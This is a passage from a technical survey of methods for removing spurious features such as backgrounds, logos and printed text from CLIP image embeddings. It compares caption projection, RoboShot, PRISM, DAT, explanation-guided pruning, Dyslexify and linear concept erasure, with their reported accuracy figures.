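Dai and Joshi's method needs to know each test image's background, so they present these results as an upper limit. When they instead deleted the embedding of one random photo from a large collection of scenes, worst-group accuracy on the ViT rose only to 42.68%. The method did better with a linear probe. Deleting the span of the embeddings of 20 random nature photos raised the ViT probe's worst-group accuracy from 72.27% to 82.40% and lowered its average accuracy from 97.83% to 95.03%. On the ResNet, the same edit raised worst-group accuracy by 1.4 points and lowered average accuracy by 6.5 points.

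In their CelebA experiment, the task was to recognize blond hair, so they deleted the embeddings of photos of bald celebrities, which show a face and its gender but no hair. Using one bald man and one bald woman raised the ViT probe's worst-group accuracy from 47.22% to 79.37% but lowered its average accuracy from 94.78% to 86.21%. As a control, they deleted the embedding of a meaningless string of letters and digits, which raised worst-group accuracy to 61.67%, exactly as much as deleting a caption naming the wrong gender. So about 14 of the 32 points gained from the photos may have little to do with finding the gender direction. This is likely because the probe rarely predicts "blond" for men, so almost any disturbance that makes it predict "blond" more often helps that group.

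### The offset between text and image embeddings

Captions could be poor substitutes for photos because CLIP's text and image embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space, an offset called the modality gap. Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues (2026) cite this gap as part of the motivation for their method in *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs*.

CLIP's training objective does little to prevent the gap. Adding the same vector $t$ to every text embedding changes the similarity between an image embedding $x$ and every text by the same amount, $x\cdot t$, so the ranking of texts for that image stays the same. The ranking of images for a given text also stays the same if $x\cdot t$ is equal for all images.

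The offset weakens any deletion that uses a single caption. In a made-up example, the first number in each embedding is the offset that all texts share, and the second is the background. The caption "water" is (0.8, 0.6), the caption "land" is (0.8, −0.6), and an image of water is (0, 0.7). Deleting the "water" direction from the image gives about (−0.34, 0.45), which keeps 64% of the original background. Subtracting "land" from "water" cancels the offset and gives (0, 1.2), and deleting that direction removes all of the background.

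In practice, similarities between text and image embeddings are low enough for this to matter. Adila, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models*, collected 100 web images for each of several simple concepts, such as "green" and "square". The average cosine similarity between the images and the concept's text embedding was between 0.21 and 0.24. Deleting a text direction with that similarity removes only about 5% of an image embedding's squared length. Two image embeddings share whatever offset is common to images, so deleting the direction of one from the other removes more.

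The offset can therefore explain why captions have less effect than photos, but not why the broad caption did harm, because a component that all texts share adds equally to $a\cdot w_y$ and $a\cdot w_o$ and cancels in the margin formula. Dai and Joshi instead blame the context that captions absorb from the pretraining data. They found that "a photo of a camel" had a high similarity to desert photos with no camels in them, and "a photo of a cow" to pastures with no cows. They saw no comparable difference for dogs in forests and deserts. If a background caption absorbs associations with typical animals in the same way, deleting its direction also deletes evidence about the animal.

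### RoboShot

RoboShot, a four-step method by Adila and colleagues, avoids the offset by using differences between captions. A language model suggests which captions to use.

1. Ask ChatGPT for the spurious differences between the classes, which might produce "water background" and "land background", and for the true visual differences, such as "short beak" and "long beak".
2. Embed each pair with CLIP's text encoder and subtract one embedding from the other. This gives harmful vectors for the spurious differences and helpful vectors for the true ones.
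3. Turn the harmful vectors into a set of perpendicular directions, do the same for the helpful vectors, and delete the harmful directions from the image embedding.
4. Double the image embedding's component along each helpful direction.

A worked example shows that an inexact vector can be good enough. It uses two axes, one for water against land and one for landbird against waterbird. The image of a landbird over water is (0.7, 0.3), the waterbird prompt is (0.4, −0.6) and the landbird prompt is (−0.4, 0.6). The image scores 0.10 for "waterbird" and −0.10 for "landbird", so it is misclassified. The harmful vector, (0.9, 0.1), is slightly off the water-land axis, but removing the image embedding's component along it gives (−0.024, 0.220), which scores 0.14 for "landbird". Increasing the component along a helpful vector, (0.1, 0.9), then gives (−0.001, 0.434), which widens the margin.

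Adila and colleagues also work out how inexact the vectors can be. Their model treats an embedding as a mixture of $k$ perpendicular concepts. A suggested vector has a fixed weight $\gamma$ on the concept it should capture and random weights with variance $\sigma^2$ on the other $k-1$. Define

$$q = \frac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2 + (k-1)\sigma^2},$$

which is roughly the share of the vector's squared length that lies on the right concept. For a single harmful vector, the expected amount of the harmful concept left after deletion is at most $1-q$ of the original. Boosting multiplies a helpful concept by at least $1+q$ on average. With 101 concepts, $\gamma = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $q$ is 0.5, so half the harmful concept could survive. Reducing $\sigma$ to 0.03 lowers that to about 8%. Small errors matter because they add up over many concepts.

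In the model, the errors are random and average out to zero. If a background caption consistently leans toward one class of bird, as Dai and Joshi's account suggests, the error is systematic and the bounds no longer apply.

Adila and colleagues tested two sizes of CLIP and two other image-text models, ALIGN and AltCLIP, on Waterbirds. The figures are worst-group accuracy in percent, except in the last two columns.

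| Encoder | Unedited | Deletion only | Boost only | Both | Average, unedited | Average, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 27.9 | 50.4 | 30.2 | 54.4 | 80.7 | 83.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.3 | 35.8 | 29.8 | 45.2 | 88.7 | 79.9 |
| AltCLIP | 35.8 | 59.0 | 35.2 | 54.8 | 90.1 | 78.5 |
| ALIGN | 50.3 | 41.6 | 56.4 | 41.0 | 72.0 | 50.9 |

Most of the gain on CLIP came from deletion, and boosting did little by itself. On ALIGN, the edit lowered average accuracy to almost 50%. Adila and colleagues plotted ALIGN's text embeddings and couldn't tell the harmful vectors from the helpful ones, and the edit collapsed the image embeddings. This is consistent with deleting before boosting. If "water background" and "long beak" point the same way, deleting the first also deletes the beak component, and doubling that component afterwards leaves it at zero. Boosting without deletion raised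 ALIGN's worst-group accuracy to 56.4% but lowered its average accuracy by 9 points.

On CelebA, RoboShot raised worst-group accuracy for both CLIP models and for ALIGN (from 77.2% to 83.4%) but lowered it for AltCLIP (from 79.7% to 77.2%). So an encoder that fails on one dataset may still work on others.

The choice of words had a large effect. In a separate Waterbirds test, deleting the directions for just "land" and "water" raised worst-group accuracy from 29.6% to 31.5%. Adila and colleagues then asked a language model for many concepts related to each word and averaged their embeddings, so that incidental associations would cancel. This raised worst-group accuracy to 55.1%, but average accuracy fell from 86.6% to 78.8%.

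The choice of language model mattered too. On Waterbirds with ViT-B/32, worst-group accuracy was 54.4% with ChatGPT's suggestions, but only 39.9% with GPT-2's, 36.5% with LLaMA's and 32.4% with Flan-T5's. On PACS, a set of photos, sketches, cartoons and art in seven classes, all three weaker models lowered worst-group accuracy from the 82.1% measured before the edit. LLaMA lowered it the most, to 71.9%. Adila and colleagues nevertheless conclude that weaker models still beat the unedited classifier.

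### PRISM

Molahasani and colleagues also get the spurious attributes from a language model. They call their plain-projection version PRISM-mini. The full method, PRISM, learns a matrix from complete scene descriptions that the language model generates.

The language model first receives the class names and a request for attributes that might bias a CLIP classifier. It then writes scene descriptions with one slot for the class and one for the attribute. Filling the slots in every combination produces a balanced set of captions, with as many waterbirds in forests as on lakes, even if such pictures are rare. Let $t_{y,a}$ be the caption for class $y$ and attribute $a$, and let $s$ be the similarity of two caption embeddings after multiplication by the matrix $P$. Leaving out constant factors, PRISM chooses $P$ to minimize

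$$\sum_{y,\;a\neq a'}\bigl(1 - s(t_{y,a},\,t_{y,a'})\bigr) \;+\; \sum_{a,\;y\neq y'}\max\bigl\{0,\; s(t_{y,a},\,t_{y',a}) - m\bigr\}.$$

The first sum pulls together captions that share a class but differ in attribute, such as "waterbird in a forest" and "waterbird on a lake". The second pushes apart captions that share an attribute but differ in class until their similarity is below $m$. Molahasani and colleagues got the best results with $m = 0.6$. At that setting, "waterbird in a forest" and "landbird in a forest" add 0.3 to the loss if their similarity is 0.9 and nothing if it is 0.5. At test time, $P$ multiplies both the image embeddings and the class prompts.

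The first sum has the same aim as the prompt pairs in Chuang and colleagues' calibration. The second is new and prevents the trivial solution of mapping every caption to the same point. But PRISM's loss lacks the calibration term that keeps $P$ close to the plain projection, so nothing in it protects information that doesn't help separate the listed classes.

The two edits gave the following results, in percent.

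| Encoder and edit | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14, unedited | 36.4 | 89.3 | 72.8 | 87.6 |
| ViT-L/14, PRISM-mini | 69.5 | 92.6 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| ViT-L/14, PRISM | 84.2 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 86.9 |
| ResNet-50, unedited | 38.3 | 92.8 | 75.8 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-50, PRISM-mini | 62.0 | 91.7 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| ResNet-50, PRISM | 70.2 | 91.9 | 83.3 | 89.0 |

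PRISM raised worst-group accuracy in all four settings and lowered average accuracy by at most 0.9 points. PRISM-mini lowered both worst-group and average accuracy on CelebA with ResNet-50, where Chuang and colleagues had also found that plain projection with their own prompts lowered worst-group accuracy. Plain projection therefore seems to have a problem on this encoder that better suggestions don't fix.

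PRISM's worst-group accuracy depended on which language model wrote the descriptions. On CelebA with ViT-L/14, it was 84.0% with GPT-4o, 81.6% with GPT-4o mini and 77.9% with o1. It was 68.3% with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model and 58.9% with a Llama model, both below the unedited classifier's 72.8%. The Llama descriptions gave the highest average accuracy of the five, 90.1%. Using too many descriptions also lowered worst-group accuracy.

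PRISM learns from text alone, so it depends on captions having the same biases as photos. Molahasani and colleagues checked this by classifying generated descriptions of birds in various places as if they were images. Worst-group accuracy was 33.1% for descriptions and 38.3% for photos, and they concluded that the biases are similar. The accuracies by group only partly support this. In one of the two groups whose background conflicts with the bird, accuracy was similar, at 41.9% for descriptions and 38.3% for photos. In the other, it was 33.1% and 87.6%. For waterbirds on water, it was 96.8% and 59.8%. The classifier often misses waterbirds in photos even when they are on water, but rarely does so in captions, so it's not obvious why a matrix learned from captions works so well on photos. This may be partly because PRISM's second sum makes the classes easier to tell apart in general.

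### Moving embeddings, rescaling scores and rewording prompts

Deletion sets every image's component along the chosen direction to zero. TIE, a method by Lu and colleagues, instead moves image embeddings along directions given by spurious text prompts. It adds the same vector to every image with a given background, so the differences between those images remain. If two images with water backgrounds have background components of 0.9 and 0.5, deletion makes both zero, while a shift of −0.7 makes them 0.2 and −0.2. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues note that TIE needs to know the spurious attribute of each test image, and that the size of the shift has to come from training data for that dataset. A variant, TIE*, doesn't need the attribute.

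Despite its name, Density-Aware Translation (DAT), Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' successor to TIE, adjusts the similarity scores and leaves the embeddings unchanged. It needs a set of reference images for each group, meaning each combination of class and spurious attribute. For a test image, DAT finds the ten nearest reference images in a group and measures whether the test image lies further out than they do. The result, $D$, is about 1 for a typical member of the group and larger for an outlier. DAT then divides the image's similarity to the group's prompt, such as "a photo of a waterbird with a land background", by $D^\lambda$. The classifier picks the class with the highest adjusted score, and it also considers an average over each class's groups.

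They motivate this with the shape of CLIP's embedding space, where common combinations cluster near the center and rare ones lie further out. Cosine similarity ignores how a group's embeddings spread around their center, so a landbird on water can have a high similarity to a waterbird prompt even though its embedding lies far from those of actual waterbirds. Under an assumption that links $D$ to probability density, they prove that the adjusted score equals the usual similarity plus a multiple of the group's log-density, up to a bounded error.

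On Waterbirds, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 10, which divides the similarity of an image with $D = 1.2$ by about 6. This change is far larger than the differences between class prompts in a zero-shot classifier. The reference images therefore probably affect predictions more than the prompts do, which makes DAT closer to a nearest-neighbor classifier with labeled examples than to a text-based edit. DAT used 56 images per group, which is the total number of waterbirds on land in the training set. DAT*, a variant that guesses the spurious attribute from prompts, still needs class labels for its reference images.

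On Waterbirds with ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy was 31.93% for the unedited classifier, 61.60% for TIE*, 78.82% for TIE, 79.75% for DAT* and 83.33% for DAT. With ResNet-50, TIE* scored slightly below the unedited classifier (34.11% against 35.36%), while DAT reached 75.08%. DAT also raised worst-group accuracy from 50.3% to 73.36% on ALIGN, where RoboShot had failed. On a set of COVID-19 chest X-rays, DAT raised it from 44.83% to 65.22%. DAT*, which has less information, reached 72.41%, so differences of a few points on that dataset may be noise.

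Another option is to change the wording of the class prompts. *SAGE* (2025) proposes a guided search over prompts and analyzes how a zero-shot prediction goes wrong. If an image of class 2 has a spurious feature whose text description is closely related to both the image and the prompt for class 1, the feature can tip the prediction to class 1. In the margin formula, the background contributes $(x\cdot a)(a\cdot w_y - a\cdot w_o)$, which is zero if both class prompts are equally similar to the background. Such prompts would make deletion unnecessary.

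### Comparing gains across papers

These papers report very different starting points for the same encoder, ViT-L/14, on the same benchmark, Waterbirds. The table lists worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Source | Unedited | Edit | After the edit | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | 45.3 | Calibrated projection | 68.8 | 23.5 |
| Molahasani and colleagues | 36.4 | PRISM | 84.2 | 47.8 |
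| Hasanebrahimi and colleagues | 31.93 | DAT | 83.33 | 51.4 |
| Adila and colleagues | 27.3 | RoboShot | 45.2 | 17.9 |

The unedited classifiers differ by 18 points, as much as RoboShot's gain. Prompt wording is one likely cause. Adila and colleagues used the class prompts "a landbird" and "a waterbird", while Hasanebrahimi and colleagues began theirs with "a photo of".

Comparisons within one paper are safer, but only if the rival methods were rerun for it. Molahasani and colleagues list RoboShot at 45.2%, the figure that Adila and colleagues published, next to their own unedited baseline of 36.4%. This makes RoboShot's gain look like 8.8 points instead of 17.9. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues give 58.86% for calibrated projection, 10 points below the original result, but this is a gain of 26.9 points over their own baseline, close to the 23.5 that Chuang and colleagues reported.

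## Pruning features that explanations show to be spurious

Before deleting a direction, someone has to name the spurious attribute or ask a language model to guess it, and few people would think to write a prompt about a company logo in the corner of a truck photo. Explanation methods don't need the name in advance. They mark the parts of an image that contribute most to a model's output, and a person judges whether those parts should matter. An engineer can then prune the encoder by switching off the internal features that respond to the unwanted parts.

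### Explaining a similarity score

An encoder doesn't predict a class, so Kauffmann and colleagues explained why it gives two images similar embeddings. Their method, BiLRP, extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP takes one output of a network, divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, and repeats this down to the pixels. The similarity of two images $x$ and $x'$ is a sum of products, one for each coordinate $k$ of the embedding $\Phi$. BiLRP therefore applies LRP to each coordinate in both images and multiplies the results:

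$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies every pixel score of one image by every pixel score of the other. Suppose two truck photos each have the embedding (0.3, 0.9), in which the truck contributes (0.3, 0.1) and a logo contributes (0, 0.8). Their similarity is 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90. The match between the two logos accounts for 0.64 of this, and the match between the two trucks for only 0.10.

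Kauffmann and colleagues found this pattern in CLIP. For two photos of garbage trucks, much of the similarity CLIP assigned came from a printed logo in the lower left corner. For photos of people holding fish, it came from the people's faces. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, two encoders that learn from images without captions, matched the truck photos by the trucks themselves, but they also matched the fish photos by the people rather than the fish.

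Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these habits more to the training objectives than to the data. Text and faces help CLIP match a picture to its caption. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to match two random crops of the same picture, and a person in the center is often enough to match them. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two causes, because CLIP was also trained on different images.

### The X-ray classifier

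PubMedCLIP is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. Kauffmann and colleagues used its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, imitating the early months of the pandemic, when positive cases were scarce. They combined 2,597 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), all taken before 2016 and therefore negative, with 535 from a public GitHub collection, of which 342 were positive. They then trained a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings.

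The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image in the test set correctly but labeled 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) as positive. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 59%. Even 23% would be a serious problem in a diagnostic tool, and someone who looked only at the overall accuracy would have missed it.

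BiLRP showed that PubMedCLIP's similarity between COVID-positive X-rays came mainly from text-like annotations on the images. LRP showed that the classifier also relied on these annotations, and that its negative predictions relied on marks in the upper right corner. Most negative training examples come from NIH, and the GitHub negatives have different marks from these, so the classifier often fails to recognize them as negative.

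This explanation of the false positives is plausible but unproven. The hospitals probably differed in equipment and patients as well as in annotations, and the embeddings clustered more by source than by diagnosis. Removing the text features from PubMedCLIP and recounting the false positives would have tested the explanation directly, but Kauffmann and colleagues pruned only the original CLIP.

BIFOLD, the authors' research institute in Berlin, reports in its account of the study, *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, that PubMedCLIP inherited its reliance on text from CLIP. The journal version of the study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

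### Removing feature maps that respond to text

Kauffmann and colleagues tested the edit on eight ImageNet classes of truck, such as garbage truck, fire engine and police van. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50 encoder. They then made a second test set by pasting a logo like those in the garbage-truck photos onto each of the 400 test images. Accuracy fell from 85.0% on the original images to 80.5% on the images with logos. Of the errors on the images with logos, 55.1% were other trucks that the classifier mistook for garbage trucks. The other encoders and a supervised ResNet-50 lost less than one percentage point.

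Kauffmann and colleagues then edited an early convolutional layer of the encoder by removing the feature maps that responded most strongly to text. Each of the layer's feature maps shows where in the image one learned pattern appears. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Maps removed | Original trucks | Trucks with an added logo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.0 | 80.5 |
| 1 | 85.0 | 83.8 |
| 2 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
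| 5 | 85.2 | 85.0 |
| 10 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| 20 | 81.2 | 81.2 |

Removing five maps gives the headline result of 85.2% and 85.0%, which recovers all the lost accuracy without lowering accuracy on the original images. Removing 20 maps also closes the gap, but accuracy on the original images drops by 3.8 points, so choosing how many maps to remove requires images both with and without the artifact. One test image accounts for 0.25 points, so the differences between removing two, five and ten maps are small. The supplement also gives the baseline as 86.6% in the text but 85.0% in the table.

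The pruned encoder has results only for trucks. Kauffmann and colleagues didn't report its accuracy on the fish task or on X-rays.

It's also unclear that pruning would help with fish. After Kauffmann and colleagues balanced the classes so that a person's presence no longer helped predict the species, Barlow Twins fell from 83.1% to 75.6% on images with people. They attribute this partly to the encoder's weak representation of fish, which pruning can't strengthen, and note that features for people are useful in many other tasks. CLIP's drop from 86.5% to 83.8% is weak evidence of a shortcut, since it scored even lower, 82.5%, on fish images without people.

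They also worked on systems that detect manufacturing defects, where they removed the spurious signal from the input images instead of pruning inside the network. PatchCore, a detector built on features from a pretrained image network, scored 0.92 on the F1 measure, which combines precision and recall. Its score fell to 0.85 when a new resizing method produced smoother images. The detectors had relied on fine pixel noise. Blurring all images, both those used to build the detector and those used to test it, gave 0.97 with the old resizing and 0.96 with the new one.

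### Shortcuts that approved explanations don't reveal

An explanation can only highlight what is in the image. Suppose a company buys a horse classifier whose training photos of horses often had a copyright tag. The company's test photos have no tags, so the classifier gets them right and the explanations highlight the horses. The staff approve the model, which then labels a cat photo as a horse because the photo has a copyright tag.

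Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023), in *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed explanation-guided exposure minimization (EGEM). The method keeps the parts of the network used for images whose explanations a user has approved, and weakens the rest in case it contains a shortcut. This doesn't require knowing what the shortcut is.

Take a weight $w$ that connects unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer. In LRP and similar explanation methods, the part of the explanation that flows through this weight is roughly $a_i w d_j$, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $d_j$ summarizes how much the output depends on unit $j$. EGEM replaces the old weight $w_{\text{old}}$ with the $w$ that minimizes

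$$\mathbb{E}\left[(a_i w d_j - a_i w_{\text{old}} d_j)^2 + \lambda\,(w d_j)^2\right],$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the approved images. The first term keeps the explanations as they were. The second penalizes any sensitivity to unit $i$, whether or not the unit is active on those images, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w = \frac{w_{\text{old}}}{1 + \lambda r}, \qquad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[d_j^2]}{\mathbb{E}[(a_i d_j)^2]}.$$

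If $a_i$ and $d_j$ are independent, $d_j$ cancels and $r$ equals $1/\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]$. The edit then amounts to multiplying the activation of unit $i$ by

$$c_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2]}{\mathbb{E}[a_i^2] + \lambda}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.05$, a unit that detects horses with a mean squared activation of 0.95 keeps 95% of its signal. A unit that detects copyright tags, with a mean squared activation of 0.0005 on photos without tags, keeps about 1%.

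The simplified factor no longer contains the explanation and depends only on how active a unit is on the approved images. The explanations matter only for deciding which images to approve. A unit for grass would survive pruning if most of the approved horses stood on grass, even if no explanation had highlighted the grass.

A single unit may also help detect both horses and tags, so shrinking it would weaken detection of both. The variant PCA-EGEM therefore applies the same factor to principal components, the directions along which a layer's activations vary most on the approved images. It keeps directions with large variation and shrinks those with little. The calibration by Chuang and colleagues uses a similar formula to do the opposite, shrinking the directions along which their prompt pairs differ most.

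Without examples of the shortcut, there's no way to measure whether the pruning is strong enough. Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest pruning that lowered accuracy on held-out clean images by at most 5%, and they recommend allowing a drop of 1% to 5%.

#### Gains and costs

Most of the tests used a classifier with a known shortcut and up to 700 shortcut-free images per class. Linhardt and colleagues measured accuracy on clean test images, then pasted the shortcut onto every test image and measured accuracy again.

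In a test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 70% of the eights in the training data had a three-pixel mark in the corner. The original model's accuracy fell by about 30 points when every test digit had the mark. PCA-EGEM almost completely closed this gap between clean and marked digits but lowered accuracy on both by about 4 points. If it had been set to allow no loss of accuracy, it would have removed the shortcut without lowering accuracy.

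In ISIC 2019, a collection of skin-lesion images, some ordinary moles have colored patches beside them. PCA-EGEM raised accuracy on images with a pasted patch by more than 10 points without lowering accuracy on clean images, though the patch still had some effect. Retraining the whole network on the clean images improved clean accuracy but barely changed accuracy on patched images, so training on images without patches doesn't necessarily teach a model to ignore patches.

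The ImageNet results were mixed. About 44% of the training photos of cartons carry a watermark and a web address. PCA-EGEM was the most robust method at telling cartons from crates and packets, but retraining did better at telling them from envelopes. In the task of telling mountain bikes from tandems, a gray frame surrounds 2.8% of the mountain-bike photos, and no method improved accuracy on framed images. Linhardt and colleagues suggest that the frame had so little effect that pruning lost more accuracy than it gained by removing the frame.

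They also tested a language model on movie reviews. They added the sentence "But that's just my unrefined opinion" to a quarter of the positive training reviews. When they added it to every test review, the original model's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 50%, which is chance. Pruning lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews to 90.1% but raised it to 88.8% on reviews with the added sentence.

On CelebA, a blond-hair classifier was pruned using 200 approved images per class, without choosing a shortcut in advance. Explanations from before and after pruning showed that the original model treated shirt collars as evidence against blond hair, and that the pruned model did so much less. The pruned model found more of the blond people among men and people with neckties or goatees, groups in which the original model had missed many. But it found fewer among people with hats and in blurry photos, probably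 because the original model had relied on weak cues such as makeup when the hair was hard to see, and pruning removed those cues. When recall rose, precision often fell, meaning that a larger share of the people the model labeled blond were not.

With as few as 25 approved images per class, pruning still protected against most of the shortcuts, but clean accuracy tended to fall because a sample that small doesn't activate all the features the task needs.

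This would be a bigger problem for a shared encoder. Linhardt and colleagues pruned each classifier for its own task, so the approved images only had to cover that task. If a provider pruned a shared encoder with approved truck photos, the edit would also weaken features that trucks don't activate, such as those for fish or tumors.

### Removing attention heads from vision transformers

Vision transformers don't have the kind of feature maps that Kauffmann and colleagues removed. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and keeps a vector, called a token, for each one. It also keeps an extra token, the class token, whose final value becomes the image embedding. In every layer, units called attention heads collect information from the patches and add it to the class token. Because these contributions are added together, an engineer can leave one out and keep the others.

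Doing this selectively requires knowing what each head contributes. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced TextSpan, an algorithm that describes each head's contributions with short phrases. Zeroing the direct contributions of heads that specialize in particular properties weakened the correlation between background and predicted bird on Waterbirds.

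*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) objects to this use of TextSpan because a person has to read the phrases and judge what each head does, and most of the relevant heads seem to encode the background. Removing them would erase the encoder's knowledge of backgrounds, when only the association between a background and a type of bird is harmful. To locate this association, *Debiasing CLIP* compares the internal contributions that matter for classifying the bird with those that matter for classifying the background. Some contributions encode the association instead of the background alone, and these respond to image patches of both the bird and its surroundings. Deleting only these would, in principle, preserve the encoder's ability to do tasks such as sorting photos into forests and lakes.

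#### Dyslexify

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) removes the attention heads that carry information about printed text, to defend against typographic attacks, in which someone adds a misleading word to an image, such as "firearm" to a photo of a banana. The researchers first trained linear probes on the class token at each layer of five CLIP models. Information about the object built up gradually across the layers, while information about the printed word appeared abruptly in the second half. By the last layer, a probe identified the word more than 99% of the time.

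To find the heads responsible, they printed text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on that area. They ranked the heads by this score and went down the list, switching off each head's contribution to the class token if doing so improved accuracy on images with misleading text. They stopped once accuracy on ordinary images fell by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row brought no improvement. This procedure switched off at most 10.1% of a model's heads.

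Hufe and colleagues also checked that these heads cause the vulnerability. The misleading word influenced the prediction less when they forced the selected heads to attend less to the patches, and more when they forced the heads to attend more to them.

The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the unedited ViT-L model, Dyslexify, and Defense-Prefix, an earlier method that learns an extra token for the text prompt and doesn't change the image encoder. The first three test sets contain real typographic attacks, and the other three contain ordinary images.

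| Test set | Unedited | Dyslexify | Defense-Prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTA-100 | 54.4 | 71.0 | 62.2 |
| Disentangling | 50.6 | 60.6 | 82.8 |
| PAINT | 61.8 | 76.4 | 71.8 |
| ImageNet-100 | 79.8 | 79.5 | 81.7 |
| Food-101 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 89.8 |
| Aircraft | 36.4 | 34.6 | 32.9 |

Dyslexify improved accuracy by 10 to 17 points on all three sets of attacks and lowered it by 0.2 to 1.7 points on ordinary images. The other four models lost less than one point on each set of ordinary images. Defense-Prefix did much better on one set of attacks, so removing heads isn't clearly the stronger defense. But Defense-Prefix edits only the text side, so it can't help a linear probe.

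On a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading words added to the images, the same model's accuracy rose from 51.9% to 72.2%, but this was still about 7 points below its accuracy on the images without words.

The edit also worked on WhyLesionCLIP, a skin-lesion model built on CLIP. Misleading text lowered the model's accuracy at detecting melanoma, a skin cancer, by up to 22 points, and Dyslexify recovered up to 19.3 points. The edit also raised accuracy on unaltered images in three of four datasets.

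Hufe and colleagues changed only what the heads write to the class token, not the patch tokens. Systems that describe images in words, such as LLaVA, also use the patch tokens, so misleading text can still reach them. Hufe and colleagues also didn't test attacks designed to get around the edit. They argue that this isn't feasible because typographic attacks aren't differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to improve them. An attacker could still try many fonts, positions and wordings and keep whatever works.

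### Pruning compared with projection

Projection with text prompts requires a person to name the attribute, but no images. Kauffmann and colleagues' pruning method doesn't require naming the artifact in advance, but someone has to inspect explanations of image pairs in which it appears. Choosing how many maps to remove also requires images with and without the artifact. Dyslexify requires knowing that text is the problem, plus labeled images with and without misleading words. EGEM requires the least knowledge of the artifact but depends most on the approved images. It can miss a shortcut that those images contain and remove a useful feature that they lack.

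Projecting a direction out of the finished embedding may leave traces of the attribute in other directions. Pruning acts earlier, before later layers combine the feature with others, so it can remove traces that a projection would miss. Pruning can also leave traces if several units carry the same information. When Kauffmann and colleagues removed only the map that responded most to text, a gap of 1.2 points remained between trucks with and without logos. An alternative to removing whole units is to correct a concept's direction within a layer.

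Printed text is a good test of what pruning destroys, because it is spurious in some tasks and essential in others. A classifier doesn't need the logo to recognize a garbage truck, but one that sorts shop fronts into pharmacies and bakeries may need to read their signs. Editing the truck prompts doesn't affect the shop classifier, while pruning text features from the shared encoder removes information about the signs from the embedding. Retraining the shop classifier's probe can't recover that information.

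Text can be useful even in the truck task, since police vans often have "police" written on them. Removing five maps didn't lower accuracy on the original trucks, probably because the classifier had enough other evidence. That may not hold for a task that depends on text, such as reading signs.

Hufe and colleagues accept this trade, releasing their pruned models separately and recommending them where the risk from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading it. A provider could offer both versions and let each team choose, but it would have to run at least the later layers of the encoder twice for every image. With a projection on the finished embedding, the encoder runs once, and the second version requires only a matrix multiplication.

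## Concept erasure fitted on labeled examples

Estimates of the spurious direction from captions, background photographs or explanations can be wrong. Labels for the spurious attribute itself remove much of the guesswork. If a clinic has marked 2,000 skin photographs as "ruler" or "no ruler", an engineer can compute how the embeddings of the two groups differ and delete the difference. Edits of this kind are called concept erasure. An eraser transforms embeddings so that a given class of models can no longer predict the chosen attribute from them. Fitting an eraser requires labels, but most erasers can then be applied to new, unlabeled images.

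Most erasers target linear models, because linear probes are a common way to build on a shared encoder and because one can prove what an eraser achieves for linear models.

### Linear guardedness

A set of embeddings linearly guards an attribute if no linear predictor that uses the embeddings has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. If 30% of the photographs show a ruler, the best constant guess is a probability of 30% for every photograph. The condition must hold for every convex loss function, including the logistic loss that ordinary probes minimize.

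Belrose et al. (2023) proved in *LEACE* that the condition holds exactly when all attribute groups have the same mean embedding. The proof for two groups is short in both directions.

If two groups have the same mean embedding, some constant prediction does at least as well as any linear model at predicting the group, as measured by expected convex loss. A linear model gives the embedding $x$ the score $b + w\cdot x$, so a group's average score is the score of its mean embedding, and both groups have the same average score. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss over a group is at least the loss at the group's average score. Replacing every prediction with the shared average score therefore never raises the expected loss.

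Now suppose that no linear model beats the best constant. Then $w = 0$ minimizes the logistic loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero there. Let $z$ be 1 for photographs with a ruler and 0 for the others, let $p$ be the share with a ruler, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the two mean embeddings. The best constant predicts $p$ for everyone, and the derivative at that point is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p - z)\,x] = p(1-p)(m_0 - m_1).$$

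This is zero only if $m_0 = m_1$.

The covariance between the embedding and a two-valued attribute is $c = p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the class means and $p$ is the fraction of examples in class 1. A linear map $P$ changes this covariance to $Pc$, so the edited embeddings linearly guard the attribute if and only if $Pc = 0$. An eraser therefore only has to map $c$ to zero, and infinitely many linear maps do that.

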